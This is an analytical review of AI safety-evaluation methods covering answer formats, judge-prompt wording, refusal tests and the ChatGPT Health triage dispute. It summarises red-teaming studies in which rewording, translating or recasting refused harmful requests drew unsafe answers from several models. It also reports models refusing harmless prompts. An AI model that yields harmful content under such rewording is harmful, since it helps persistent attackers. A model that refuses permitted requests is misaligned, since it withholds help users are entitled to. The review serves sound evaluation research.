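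A lenient judge could account for all of the sycophancy gap. Suppose models resisted the user's view in 33.7% of open answers, as they did in multiple choice, and the judge passed all of these plus 30% of the sycophantic ones. The score would be 33.7 + 0.30 × 66.3 = 53.6%, almost the reported figure. On BBQ, the judge would have to pass about 85% of the wrong answers, which is much less plausible. Gringras had a language model check 30 open BBQ answers, and it found no lenient verdicts. But no person re-marked the open answers, and a check on BBQ is weak evidence of how leniently the judge treats sycophancy.

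In the SafetyBench comparison by Zhang and colleagues, people marked the replies to both rewritten versions of the questions, so a change of scorer can't explain the difference between them. Replies to fully open questions were safe 25 percentage points more often than replies to questions that kept the list of ideas. Dropping only the lettered answers made a difference of about 5 points, which suggests that the ideas matter more than the letters. The evidence comes from six models from 2023 and from questions that at least one of them had failed, so the size of the effect may be different now.

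The scoring method also changed the main study's findings about refusals. An earlier version of *Safety Under Scaffolding* identified refusals by searching for keywords. On the same 11,622 responses, agreement between the keyword method and the model judge was 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gringras reports that keywords would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For example, DeepSeek appeared to soften by 14.2 points on borderline requests under keyword scoring, but moved 3.6 points in the other direction under the judge. The estimated rate at which the scaffolds' intermediate calls leaked information was 39.3% with keywords and 4.4% with the judge. This does not affect the format gap, because Gringras did not use keywords to score either format.

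### Rewording the judge's instructions

A model judge avoids the crudest errors of keyword matching, but its verdicts depend on its instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) collected one response from each of six models to each of the 400 requests in HarmBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same responses under 12 sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Half the sets told the judge to assess each claim in a response separately, and the other half told it to assess the response as a whole. Half of each group also cast the judge as a safety expert. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings.

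The judge marked between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses as harmful, although the responses never changed. Changing only the wording, with the structure and the role held fixed, moved the share by up to 20.1 points. Other models were less affected, and GPT-4.1's share moved by only 2.1 points.

Most of the change probably comes from copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the total. Their rate changed by 39.6 points, perhaps because it's unclear whether paraphrasing a protected text is harmful. The rate for chemical and biological requests changed by only 4.3 points, but its average was 5.5%, so one laboratory's estimate of dangerous answers could still be twice another's.

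The order of the models was more stable than the rates. DeepSeek was the least safe under every set of judge instructions, but models with closer rates changed places. Under one wording the judge marked 7.9% of GLM-5's responses and 5.8% of Claude Sonnet's as harmful, and under another it marked 15.0% and 16.8%. Zhang had no human verdicts to check against, so the study shows that the judge's verdicts vary with its instructions but not which instructions give the right verdicts. It also does not show how rewording would affect a sycophancy judge, though an effect of similar size could create or erase the 19.6-point format gap.

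### Whether one number can summarise a model's safety

Developers and buyers would like a single safety score for each model. Gringras estimated how reliable one would be if it averaged the four benchmarks over the direct calls and the three scaffolds. The measure is a generalisability coefficient:

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{model}}{\sigma^2_{model} + \sigma^2_{error}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{model}$ is the variance between models that would remain with other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same kind, and $\sigma^2_{error}$ is the variance due to using these particular ones. A value of 1 means the average separates models perfectly, and 0 means differences between averages reflect only the choice of tests.

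The estimate was 0.251. Gringras puts $\sigma^2_{model}$ at about 0.00069, which implies an error variance of about 0.0021. The standard deviation is about 2.6 percentage points for the lasting differences between models and about 4.5 for the error. With these figures, a model that leads by 3 points could easily fall behind if the evaluator chose different benchmarks.

But the 95% interval for $G$ runs from 0 to 0.879, or from useless to very good. It is this wide because the calculation uses only five models. Gemini is left out because it had no valid sycophancy answers. Small changes to the data also change the estimate a lot. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy test and falls to 0 if the excluded answers are included.

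Gringras concludes that the result doesn't support using a single score to decide whether to release a model. That is right, but the same interval doesn't show that a single score must be unreliable. Settling the question would take many more models. More benchmarks would make the score more reliable, and Gringras projects a coefficient of 0.51 for twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds. Even a highly reliable score would only show that models keep their order on tests like these, and it could still be a poor measure of harm to users.

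### What each format can support

A failure in either format is evidence that the model can fail in that way. A model that picks a harmful option from a list has endorsed a bad idea someone showed it, and users do ask chatbots whether their own ideas are safe. Failures under map-reduce are harder to interpret. DeepSeek gave biased answers to 2.7% of the ambiguous BBQ questions when asked directly and to 28.9% through the map-reduce scaffold, so a scaffold can bring out bias in a model that rarely shows it. But the bias may appear only when the final call has to choose from a list.

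For some harms, multiple-choice tests may underestimate how safe a model is on open questions. All five models Gringras tested scored lower on multiple choice for both bias and sycophancy, and the two studies from 2023 also found more failures in that format. A very good multiple-choice score on these subjects is therefore some reassurance about open questions, unless the open-question scores were higher only because the judge was lenient. This doesn't apply to harms that depend on knowledge, because a model that picks the correct dose from four options may not give it when a patient asks. Medical triage tests that force a chatbot to answer with a letter raise further problems of this kind.

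Comparisons between models hold up when the models' scores are far apart. The six models in the SafetyBench comparison kept roughly the same order in every format, and the least safe model in Zhang's study ranked last under every version of the judge's instructions. A lead of a few points can depend on the format or the judge. Gringras built most of the test software with help from Claude Opus 4.6, one of the tested models, so comparisons that involve Opus need independent replication. There is still a map-reduce loss of 5.6 points when Opus is left out.

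None of these scores estimates how often a model fails in use. To estimate that, an evaluator would have to send the kinds of questions users ask, without multiple-choice options, through the product's own scaffold, and use human marks to correct for the judge's errors.

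## Refusal tests that use one wording per request

An evaluator who lets a model answer freely still has to choose how to word each request. Most benchmarks of harmful requests use one standard wording for each request, though some use several. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes HarmBench and JailbreakBench as standardised and SORRY-Bench as including diverse phrasings.

A fixed wording lets laboratories compare scores, because every model receives the same text. It also helps to isolate whatever the benchmark is meant to vary. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) has 47 sets of three protein-design prompts that share a task but name proteins of increasing biological risk. But the phrasing also varies a little within a set, where one prompt may ask for a protocol and another for a methodology, so it could account for part of any difference in refusals. A fixed wording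 also saves money, because each extra wording adds another set of replies to collect and judge.

People who read the result as the model's refusal rate assume that wording makes no difference, or at least that the differences cancel out over hundreds of requests. The second assumption can be true even when the first is false, because a model can refuse the same share of requests under two wordings but refuse different requests under each.

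### Early findings on prompt format

Concern about wording began with tests of accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout of prompts, such as spacing, separators and capital letters. On one task, changing the layout changed LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by 76 percentage points. With ten layouts per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. The researchers recommended reporting a range instead of a single score.

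Much of that sensitivity may have come from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven newer models with 12 prompt templates. On one set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 28 points under the older automatic scoring and 0.5 points with a model judge. Although the average was stable, some answers still changed between right and wrong. When people marked a sample of the answers, only 73% of questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates.

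### How equal averages can hide different failures

Refusals can behave in the same way. In this invented example, a model receives ten harmful requests in three wordings.

| Request | Standard wording | Second wording | Third wording | Unsafe at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | unsafe | safe | unsafe | yes |
| B | unsafe | unsafe | safe | yes |
| C | safe | unsafe | safe | yes |
| D | safe | safe | unsafe | yes |
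| E to J | safe | safe | safe | no |
| Share unsafe | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

The last column is the union, the share of requests that draw an unsafe answer under at least one wording. If all three wordings had failed on A and B only, each would still have a rate of 20%, but the union would be 20% too. The separate rates therefore don't determine the union. Writing $r_j$ for the unsafe rate under wording $j$ and $U$ for the union, they only set limits on it:

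$$\max_j r_j \le U \le \min\left(1, \sum_j r_j\right)$$

### Five forms of 370 requests

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured the union on real models in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They took 370 requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, covering physical harm, cyber-abuse, fraud and violence. Each request came in its standard wording and four others: a paraphrase, a translation, a mixture of two languages and an indirect question. They prepared all the texts in advance, mostly with translation software, so every model received the same ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each reply contained useful harmful content.

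Averaged over the five models, the unsafe rate was between 8% and 13% for every form. Zhou and colleagues compared each model's rate under each new form with its rate under the standard wording. Of the 20 differences, six were significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five were decreases, and the only increase was GPT-4o-mini's, from 7.6% to 13.5% under one form. However, the tests had little power to detect small effects, and some models varied much more than the average. DeepSeek-V3's unsafe rate ranged from 6.8% to 20.0% across the forms.

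The unions were much higher than the rates for the standard wording. The table gives the percentage of requests that drew an unsafe answer.

| Model | Standard wording | Worst single form | At least one of five forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.9 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 25.1 |

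Zhou and colleagues report that the share of requests that got an unsafe response under at least one wording was 1.3 to 2.2 times the share under the standard wording, although their figures give 2.3 for GPT-4o. Between 5% and 13% of requests got a safe response under the standard wording but an unsafe one under another.

### Whether the wording is responsible

The union rate can't be lower than the standard rate, because it includes the standard wording. It would also grow if an evaluator sent the same text five times and the model sometimes answered differently. The comparison with the worst single form has the same problem. The union rate exceeded that form's rate by 3.3 to 12.9 points, and the 95% intervals excluded zero for all five models. But this difference can't be negative either, so a few requests that fail only under another form are enough to produce such an interval.

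The best control was a repeated run, in which Zhou and colleagues sent the standard wording five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 at temperature 0, the setting that makes replies least random. DeepSeek's text differed in 98% of the repeats, but no request that was safe at first became unsafe for either model. When the wording varied across the five forms, 9.2% of requests became unsafe for GPT-4o-mini and 6.2% for DeepSeek-V3. This is good evidence that wording matters for these two models. Zhou and colleagues did not run this control on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest gap.

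Other models respond less consistently to identical text. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, five times at each of four temperatures. Even at temperature 0, between 5% and 12% of requests changed label across the five runs, partly because the judge was inconsistent. At temperature 1, the share was 13% to 24%. Larsen's judge used three labels (refuse, partly comply and comply), which leaves more room for changes than a choice between safe and unsafe. The requests also included many about copyright, by far the least stable category in Larsen's detailed analysis of one model, whereas Zhou and colleagues had no such category. The two results are therefore compatible, but a test of several wordings at a higher temperature needs its own repeated runs to separate the effect of wording from ordinary randomness.

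Rewording a request can also change its intent. The judge rated the original intent as preserved in 92% to 94% of cases for the paraphrases and both kinds of translated text, but in only 82% for the indirect questions. Some of the indirect questions had become milder, which partly explains their low unsafe rates. Counting only the forms that kept the intent lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's union from 27.8% to 25.9% and did not change the unions for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. The same judge rated both intent and harm, so this check is not fully independent.

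Changes to a judge's instructions can change measured harm rates, and a judge that is less accurate in one language might likewise create an apparent effect of wording. One person marked 185 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. Chance-corrected agreement between the person and the judge on unsafe answers was 0.86, and it stayed above 0.8 for English, Chinese and mixed text.

### Harmless requests change too

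Zhou and colleagues ran the same procedure on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest. Between 6% and 18% of these got an answer in the standard wording and a refusal in another. For two of the five models, this was more common than new unsafe answers to reworded harmful requests. The harmful and harmless prompts covered different topics, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, rewording seems to make refusals less predictable, not just weaken them.

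*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* by Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) studies this on a larger scale, with about 10,000 prompts intended to be harmless, grouped into clusters of paraphrases. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused 4.7% of them. By the study's measure, 41% of Mistral's refusals strongly conflicted with its acceptance of similar prompts, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. Part of this difference comes from the cut-off for a strong conflict, because the models' average conflict scores were much closer (0.74 and 0.67). The filter for paraphrases was also fairly loose, so some prompts in a cluster may have differed in meaning.

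### Changing the system prompt instead

Weidener and colleagues kept the requests the same and varied the system prompt. They gave five models 36 of their biology prompts under four alternatives to their usual system prompt, five times each. One alternative was no system prompt, one gave the model a professional role, one vouched for the user, and one told the model to refuse when in doubt. The table shows the percentage of prompts refused.

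| Model | Range over the first three alternatives | With the instruction to refuse when in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4 to 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6 to 87.2 | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.4 to 15.0 | 31.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0 | 35.6 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0 | 86.7 |

Across all four alternatives, refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 points for the Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the others. Most of the change comes from an explicit order to refuse more, so it reflects models following their operator's instructions rather than sensitivity to wording. Without that order, the rates for Mistral and Nova did not change.

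The stability of the Anthropic models also needs careful interpretation. Most of their refusals were content-filter responses, and Weidener and colleagues infer that a filter acts before the request reaches the model. Both models refused every prompt in the two higher-risk groups under every system prompt, so only their responses to the harmless prompts could vary. Sonnet's refusal rate on those prompts ranged from 41.7% to 61.7%.

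When the system prompt included the instruction to refuse when in doubt, Nova refused more than Sonnet did. Under the other three alternative prompts, Nova refused nothing. These results show that an evaluator should use the product's own system prompt, though they don't test the wording of requests.

### Twenty-five variants of a refused request

Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, took 66 requests that GPT-4.1 had refused and 65 that GPT-4o had refused, and tried 25 variants of each. GPT-4.1 refused 94.7% of the variants and GPT-4o refused 95.6%. But GPT-4.1 fully or partially answered at least one variant for 31.8% of its requests, and GPT-4o did so for 27.7%.

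If the failures had been spread evenly and independently, about 74% of GPT-4.1's requests would have failed at least once in 25 tries. Less than half that share did, so the failures were concentrated in a minority of requests. Those requests failed on about four of their 25 variants on average.

Heverin's results are weaker evidence about wording than the five-form study. Heverin reports no repeated runs of the original text, so some of the failures may be random. Some variants also asked for more or less detail, which changes the request itself. Heverin included only requests that the model had refused, so the figures measure how firm those refusals were, not how often the models answer harmful requests in general.

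### Persistent users and ordinary users

The union is most relevant when a user wants a particular harmful answer and keeps trying. Under the study's conditions, a user who tried all five forms on GPT-4o would get an unsafe answer to 12.4% of the requests instead of 5.4%. In practice, the figure would be higher if the user adapted each attempt to the last reply, or lower if the company noticed the attempts and blocked the account.

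The figure also depends on how many attempts the test allows. In the five-form study, a single form found on average 53% of the requests in the union and three forms found 85%. Five forms found 100% by definition, since the union is everything those five found, and a sixth might add more. The unions from five forms and from 25 variants are therefore not comparable. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) recommend fixing the number of attempts in advance, which would also prevent the kind of unequal comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised.

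For people who ask once, the union is the wrong number. If a share $w_j$ of them use wording $j$, whatever they are asking for, the rate of unsafe answers to these requests is

$$\sum_j w_j r_j$$

which can never exceed the rate for the worst single form. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, no mixture of the five forms gives more than 14.9%, although the union is 27.8%. The standard wording was itself that model's worst form, so it overstates the rate for every other mixture. If users chose the five forms equally often, the standard wording would give too high a rate for three of the five models and too low a rate for two. Zhou and colleagues call it an optimistic estimate of unsafe behaviour, which is true of what a persistent user can get but not of single attempts in general. Most ordinary users never send such requests at all, so even a correct mixture would not give the share of all conversations that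 turn harmful.

One unsafe answer to a standard wording shows that a failure exists. A low rate of unsafe answers on standard wordings does not put an upper limit on how often someone could get one by trying several wordings. An evaluator who needs that limit has to test several wordings and state how many. Testing more wordings can also change how models compare. Gemini 2.5 Pro was level with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the standard wording (14.9% and 15.1%) and safer on three of the other four forms, but it had the highest share of requests answered unsafely in at least one form of all five models. A buyer worried about single requests might reasonably prefer Pro, while one worried about persistent attackers might prefer Flash. To estimate how often users who make harmful requests succeed, an evaluator would need to know how those users word their requests, and none of these studies sampled those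 wordings.

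## The dispute over ChatGPT Health and emergency triage

In February 2026, a dispute about answer formats and wording in a test of ChatGPT Health became public. OpenAI had launched the product, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January. Two days later, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai began testing how well it does triage, or deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, reported that it under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. OpenAI and some other researchers replied that the test was too unlike the way people use the product.

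### How the test produced 51.6%

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added objective data such as laboratory results and vital signs. They made 16 variants of each of these 60 cases, varying the patient's race and gender. Some variants also added an obstacle to getting care or a remark from family or friends who played down the symptoms. They sent each of the 960 prompts in a new conversation.

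Three doctors used published guidelines to place each case on a scale of four levels:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

Half the cases had one accepted triage level, and the other half had two neighbouring levels. Suspected appendicitis, for example, could be C or D. Only four cases had D as the sole correct answer.

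The answer template required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, explain its answer in at most 150 words, choose one letter and state its confidence as a percentage. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask clarifying questions.

The four emergency cases cover two conditions, asthma and early diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. The asthma patient is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours, with only partial relief from four uses of a rescue inhaler. The DKA patient is 23 and has type 1 diabetes. Each case had 16 variants, which gave 64 answers, and 33 of them were C instead of D. The table, from the supplement by Ramaswamy and colleagues, shows where those 33 answers occurred.

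| Condition | With objective data | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| DKA | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. The 95% interval around 51.6% would run from about 39% to 64% if the 64 answers were independent, but the variants of a case mostly got the same answer, so 16 variants give little more information than a few would. One of the article's peer reviewers argued that, across the whole study, the researchers had not really tested the product 960 times if the variations hardly affected its answers.

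During peer review, the researchers added four classic emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery). ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 answers. Pooling these with the original 64 lowers the under-triage rate from 33 in 64 (51.6%) to 33 in 192 (17.2%). The rate among emergencies that users describe depends on how many of them resemble the asthma and DKA cases, so neither figure measures it. If a tenth do and the rest are classic emergencies, the same results imply a rate of about 5%.

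ChatGPT Health was more accurate in the middle of the scale. When only one level was correct, it was right 93.0% of the time for B and 76.9% for C. It was right only 35.2% of the time for A, because it usually sent patients to a doctor when they could have stayed at home.

### Objections in the peer review

*Nature Medicine* published the reviewers' comments with the article. One reviewer expected real users to write long, unstructured messages and said nobody had checked whether the doctors' cases resembled such messages. The same reviewer thought people in a true emergency would more often call an ambulance than consult a chatbot. Another reviewer found the prompts unrepresentative of patients and suggested letting the product answer freely, then mapping its answers to the four levels. This reviewer also asked whether the researchers had tried other prompts, and worried that a major claim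 rested on four cases.

The journal's editors asked for any available data on actual use, but Ramaswamy and colleagues had none. They confirmed that they had used a single template throughout and had not tested alternative wordings, and they added the requirement to answer by choosing a letter to the article's limitations. They also described the study more explicitly as a stress test, as a reviewer had suggested. The submitted manuscript's title referred to under-triage in "consumer-facing artificial intelligence", but the published title names only ChatGPT Health.

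### The authors' defence

Their main argument for standard wording is that it isolates causes. If the prompts about Black patients had also been longer or vaguer than those about white patients, a difference in triage could have come from race or from the wording. This is a good reason to use fixed text in a paired test. In the cases with two acceptable triage levels, for example, 13.3% of answers differed from the baseline recommendation when family or friends played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% when they did not. But the 51.6% figure isn't a comparison between two conditions, so this argument doesn't support it.

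Calling the study a stress test answers the complaint that emergencies are a small part of ordinary use. HealthBench, OpenAI's own set of tests for health conversations, includes emergency referrals. Ramaswamy and colleagues add that ChatGPT Health is available at all hours, doesn't screen out urgent cases, and could do serious harm by missing one. These are sensible reasons to look for failures in difficult emergencies, but they don't show how often such failures happen.

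The authors wrote that the error rates they measured "likely constitute a lower bound on real-world performance". They reasoned that the test cases were complete, orderly and clear, so a product that fails on them is unlikely to do better with the incomplete messages that real patients send. They were more cautious in their reply to one reviewer, writing that only a direct test on natural messages could show the direction and size of any difference.

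The lower-bound argument is weak, partly because it conflicts with the description of the study as a stress test. Tidy messages may make the test easier than real use, but difficult emergencies make it harder. Both effects are part of the population gap, and nobody knows which is larger without data on real messages. The template adds a processing gap, which could also make the test easier or harder than real use.

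The study's own results don't clearly support the argument either. Removing the objective data made the messages less complete, yet under-triage of emergencies fell from 56.2% to 46.9%. That drop could easily be due to chance, but evidence for a lower bound would have to show under-triage rising when the data are removed. For patients who could safely stay at home, removing the data raised over-triage from 34.4% to 95.3%, so the argument is more plausible for unnecessary visits to a doctor than for missed emergencies.

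### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI welcomed the research but said the study did not reflect typical use. According to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), a spokesperson said the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a single recommendation from a single prompt. The company also said that only a limited number of people had access and that it was still improving the product before a wider release. According to Pulse, a British magazine for doctors, OpenAI also said it continuously updates the model.

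The objection about conversation is right that the test differed from real use, since the template told ChatGPT Health to choose a letter even when it would normally ask a question. But that doesn't show that conversation would have corrected the errors. In the asthma case with objective data, ChatGPT Health already had the patient's oxygen level, breathing rate and peak flow (a measure of how fast the patient can breathe out), and still recommended C in 13 of 16 answers. Follow-up questions seem more likely to help when the missing information would reveal the emergency.

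The forced letter also can't explain everything about these answers, because the template asked for an explanation in ordinary prose as well. In examples in the supplement, ChatGPT Health described the asthma attack as not immediately life-threatening because the patient could still speak in full sentences, which is consistent with the letter C.

### New scenarios with and without the template

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) report two studies that tested how much the format matters. The group is based mainly at Macquarie University in Sydney. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region, so they used general models that developers can access directly.

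The first test used 17 new scenarios, which language models had written under a doctor's direction. GPT-5.2, two Claude models and two Gemini models received them first in the exam-style template and then as plain patient messages. Two model judges converted the free-text answers to triage levels. The models chose the right level 63.6% of the time with the template and 70.1% without it, a gain of 6.4 points before rounding.

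For one asthma case, the researchers then kept the medical content the same and changed only the form of the answer. Each model answered 25 times in each form, and the table shows how often it recommended emergency care.

| Model | Forced letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
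| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

This shows that requiring a letter answer can make a model appear to fail even if it recommends emergency care when answering in its own words. No other part of the template had as large an effect. For instance, telling models not to ask clarifying questions left GPT-5.2's score on the asthma and DKA cases unchanged.

The effect doesn't carry over consistently to the original cases. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in only 4 of the 25 forced-letter answers in the table, but with the full template it did so for all 16 variants of the original symptom-only asthma case. Opus recommended emergency care in all 25 of its forced-letter answers in the table, but with the full template it did so for only 7 of the 16 original asthma variants and 9 of the 16 symptom-only DKA variants. Wording also mattered on the new case, where Opus failed all five times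 when it answered a more patient-like version with the template. The remark from family or friends seems to have had a large effect. Across the asthma and DKA variants, Opus recommended emergency care for 13 of 16 without the remark and 3 of 16 with it.

The overall gain of 6.4 points is also hard to attribute to the template. The researchers removed the system prompt at the same time, and some of the patient messages left out measurements that the structured versions included. Every model recognised DKA every time, but the new DKA patient had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting and breathing rapidly. The patient in the original case had early DKA and could still keep down sips of water.

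### The original cases in four formats

The replication tested six models on the basic variant of each of the 60 original cases, with two runs in most formats. A language model rewrote each case as a patient's message without adding or removing facts. A second doctor, who had not seen any of the models' answers, checked the rewrites, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the content or urgency.

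They tested the original wording and the patient wording, each with forced-letter and free-text answers. The table shows the share of answers within the accepted range for all 60 cases, then the under-triage rate for the four emergency cases.

| Wording | Form of answer | Accuracy, all cases | Under-triage, emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Full template with a letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
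| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient message | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Free text had scored higher than the template on the new scenarios, but here patient messages with free-text answers scored 3.1 points lower than the original prompt. The same messages scored highest when the models had to answer with a letter. An earlier version of the paper had presented natural interaction as a fix for the models' triage failures, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say that the evidence does not support this in general. They also changed the title, which had attributed the failures to format, "not model capability".

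The differences in overall accuracy are small, and the reported p-values of about 0.02 overstate the evidence for them. The tests treated 360 combinations of model and case as separate observations, although all came from 30 scenarios. The researchers acknowledge this and plan a better analysis. Results also varied by model. Opus lost 9.2 points when it answered patient messages in free text instead of using the original template, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each gained 0.8.

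The emergency results vary much more between formats, but they come from the same four cases as the original headline figure. The next table shows how often the six models together recommended the emergency department in 12 runs. Where two numbers appear, the two judges disagreed.

| Emergency case | Original template | Patient message, free text | Patient message, letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKA with laboratory results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
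| DKA, symptoms only | 12 | 3 or 6 | 12 |
| Asthma with objective data | 12 | 7 or 8 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The replication also bears on the lower-bound argument. Patient wording did not lower accuracy when the models replied with a letter, and under-triage of emergencies was almost the same (10 of 48 answers, compared with 8). When models answered patient messages in free text, the judges recorded 103 cases of under-triage on symptom-only messages and 34 on those with objective data. This fits the expectation that models miss more urgent cases when messages are incomplete, although part of the increase may come from the original researchers keeping the same labels after removing the data. The rewrites preserved every fact, so they don't show what happens when a patient forgets an important symptom.

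### How same-day advice became an error

In every free-text error on the emergency cases, the judges scored the recommendation as C. In the symptom-only DKA case, the typical response was that the symptoms looked like DKA and that the patient should check glucose and ketones (acids that build up in DKA) at once, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not test.

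The four-point scale has no level for this advice. C means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which is slower than the models recommended, and D means going to the emergency department immediately. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had told the judges to score the main recommendation and ignore advice about what to do if something else happened. The judges therefore usually chose C, and the answer counted as a missed emergency.

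Whether that score reflects harm depends on what patients do. In a hypothetical example, three patients with DKA receive this advice. One finds high ketones and goes to hospital. Another has no test strips and also goes, because the advice covers that possibility. The third notices only the words "see a doctor today" and waits for an afternoon appointment. Only the third patient's emergency care is delayed, but the scoring rule counts all three answers as failures. Scoring all three as D would miss that delay. A score that reflected harm would require evidence about how patients respond to conditional advice.

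By a keyword count, 60% of all free-text answers to patient messages said the patient might need more urgent care, depending on information the model did not have, and 37% asked at least one direct question. Keyword counts can be inaccurate, as Gringras found with refusals, but the examples support the idea that a single free-text answer is often the start of an exchange.

The models produced a new answer for each format, so being asked for a letter may have made them choose more urgent care. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't show that the advice was identical in both formats, but they sometimes write as though it was and only the score changed. A clearer test would ask each model for a letter immediately after its free-text answer, then compare that letter with the judges' labels.

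The doctors also disagree about the right triage level. One who audited 24 of the answers thought C was appropriate and safe in the two sampled from the symptom-only asthma and DKA cases. According to Medical Economics, Ramaswamy told NBC News that any doctor would send the asthma patient to the emergency department. His group relied on published guidelines and three doctors, who agreed closely (0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect). That is better support for a label than one auditor's opinion of two answers. The disagreement still matters for the headline figure, because most of the original errors came from the asthma case.

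### ChatGPT Health compared with other systems

The six models averaged 81.8% on the original cases with the original template, and ChatGPT Health scored 80.0% on the same 60 prompts. On the four emergency cases, the six models under-triaged 16.7% of the time. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested only the basic variant of each case, so they say the fair comparison for ChatGPT Health is one error in four, or 25%.

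That comparison probably makes ChatGPT Health look better than it was, because it used only one answer per case. ChatGPT Health's one error was on the asthma case with objective data. It was counted as correct on the symptom-only version because it recommended the emergency department for the basic variant, but it recommended C for the other 15 variants.

The asthma case with objective data allows a clearer comparison. All 12 answers from the six models recommended the emergency department, but only 3 of ChatGPT Health's 16 did. Some of ChatGPT Health's prompts included the remark from family or friends or an obstacle to care, but neither had a significant effect on its under-triage in cases with a single correct level. The six models and ChatGPT Health were given the same template, so the template can't fully explain the difference. ChatGPT Health may have used a less capable model, since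 the study log lists GPT-5-mini.

OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool, also did better on the same benchmark. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies, with a rate of 0% when the prompts included objective data and 25% when they included only symptoms.

These comparisons are decent evidence that ChatGPT Health answered this set of prompts worse than several alternatives did in January 2026. They are weaker evidence that it was worse in conversation, because the template doesn't affect all systems equally. On the new asthma case, the forced letter lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 25 to 0 but did not change the Claude models' scores. ChatGPT Health could also have been unusually sensitive to it.

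Tests run through a developer interface also can't replace tests of the product, which may add its own instructions and safety software. In a small extension of their study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues added clinical triage instructions before the patient messages. GPT-5.3 Instant then scored 90.0%, its best result in the study, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from about 81% in the main formats to 66.7%. Each result comes from a single run, but together they suggest that hidden product instructions could make a large difference.

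### When members of the public write the messages

Unlike the tests above, the experiment by Bean and colleagues had members of the public consult a chatbot about medical scenarios in their own words. Riddle (2026) reports in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* that participants identified the condition only about a third of the time afterwards. Only 43% made the right decision about what to do next, such as going to the emergency department or staying at home.

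Two participants described the same life-threatening headache differently. One called it the worst headache they had ever had, and the chatbot sent them to the emergency department. The other did not, and the chatbot recommended aspirin and staying at home. Bean told Riddle that people don't know what to tell the model, whereas doctors learn to ask about symptoms a patient might not think to mention.

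This result is the best evidence for the concern behind the lower-bound argument, because the models had done well on the same scenarios when tested without participants. It also gives reason to doubt that conversation fixes the problem, since many participants still reached the wrong decision when they could exchange several messages with the chatbots.

The experiment doesn't supply the missing rate for ChatGPT Health, however. OpenAI points out that it used an older version of ChatGPT and says the company has since addressed some of the concerns. The participants were also acting out written scenarios, and someone who is actually in pain may describe it better or worse. The 43% measures people's decisions, while the 51.6% measures a product's answers, and a person can ignore good advice or go to hospital despite bad advice.

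### Psychiatric emergencies and respiratory questions

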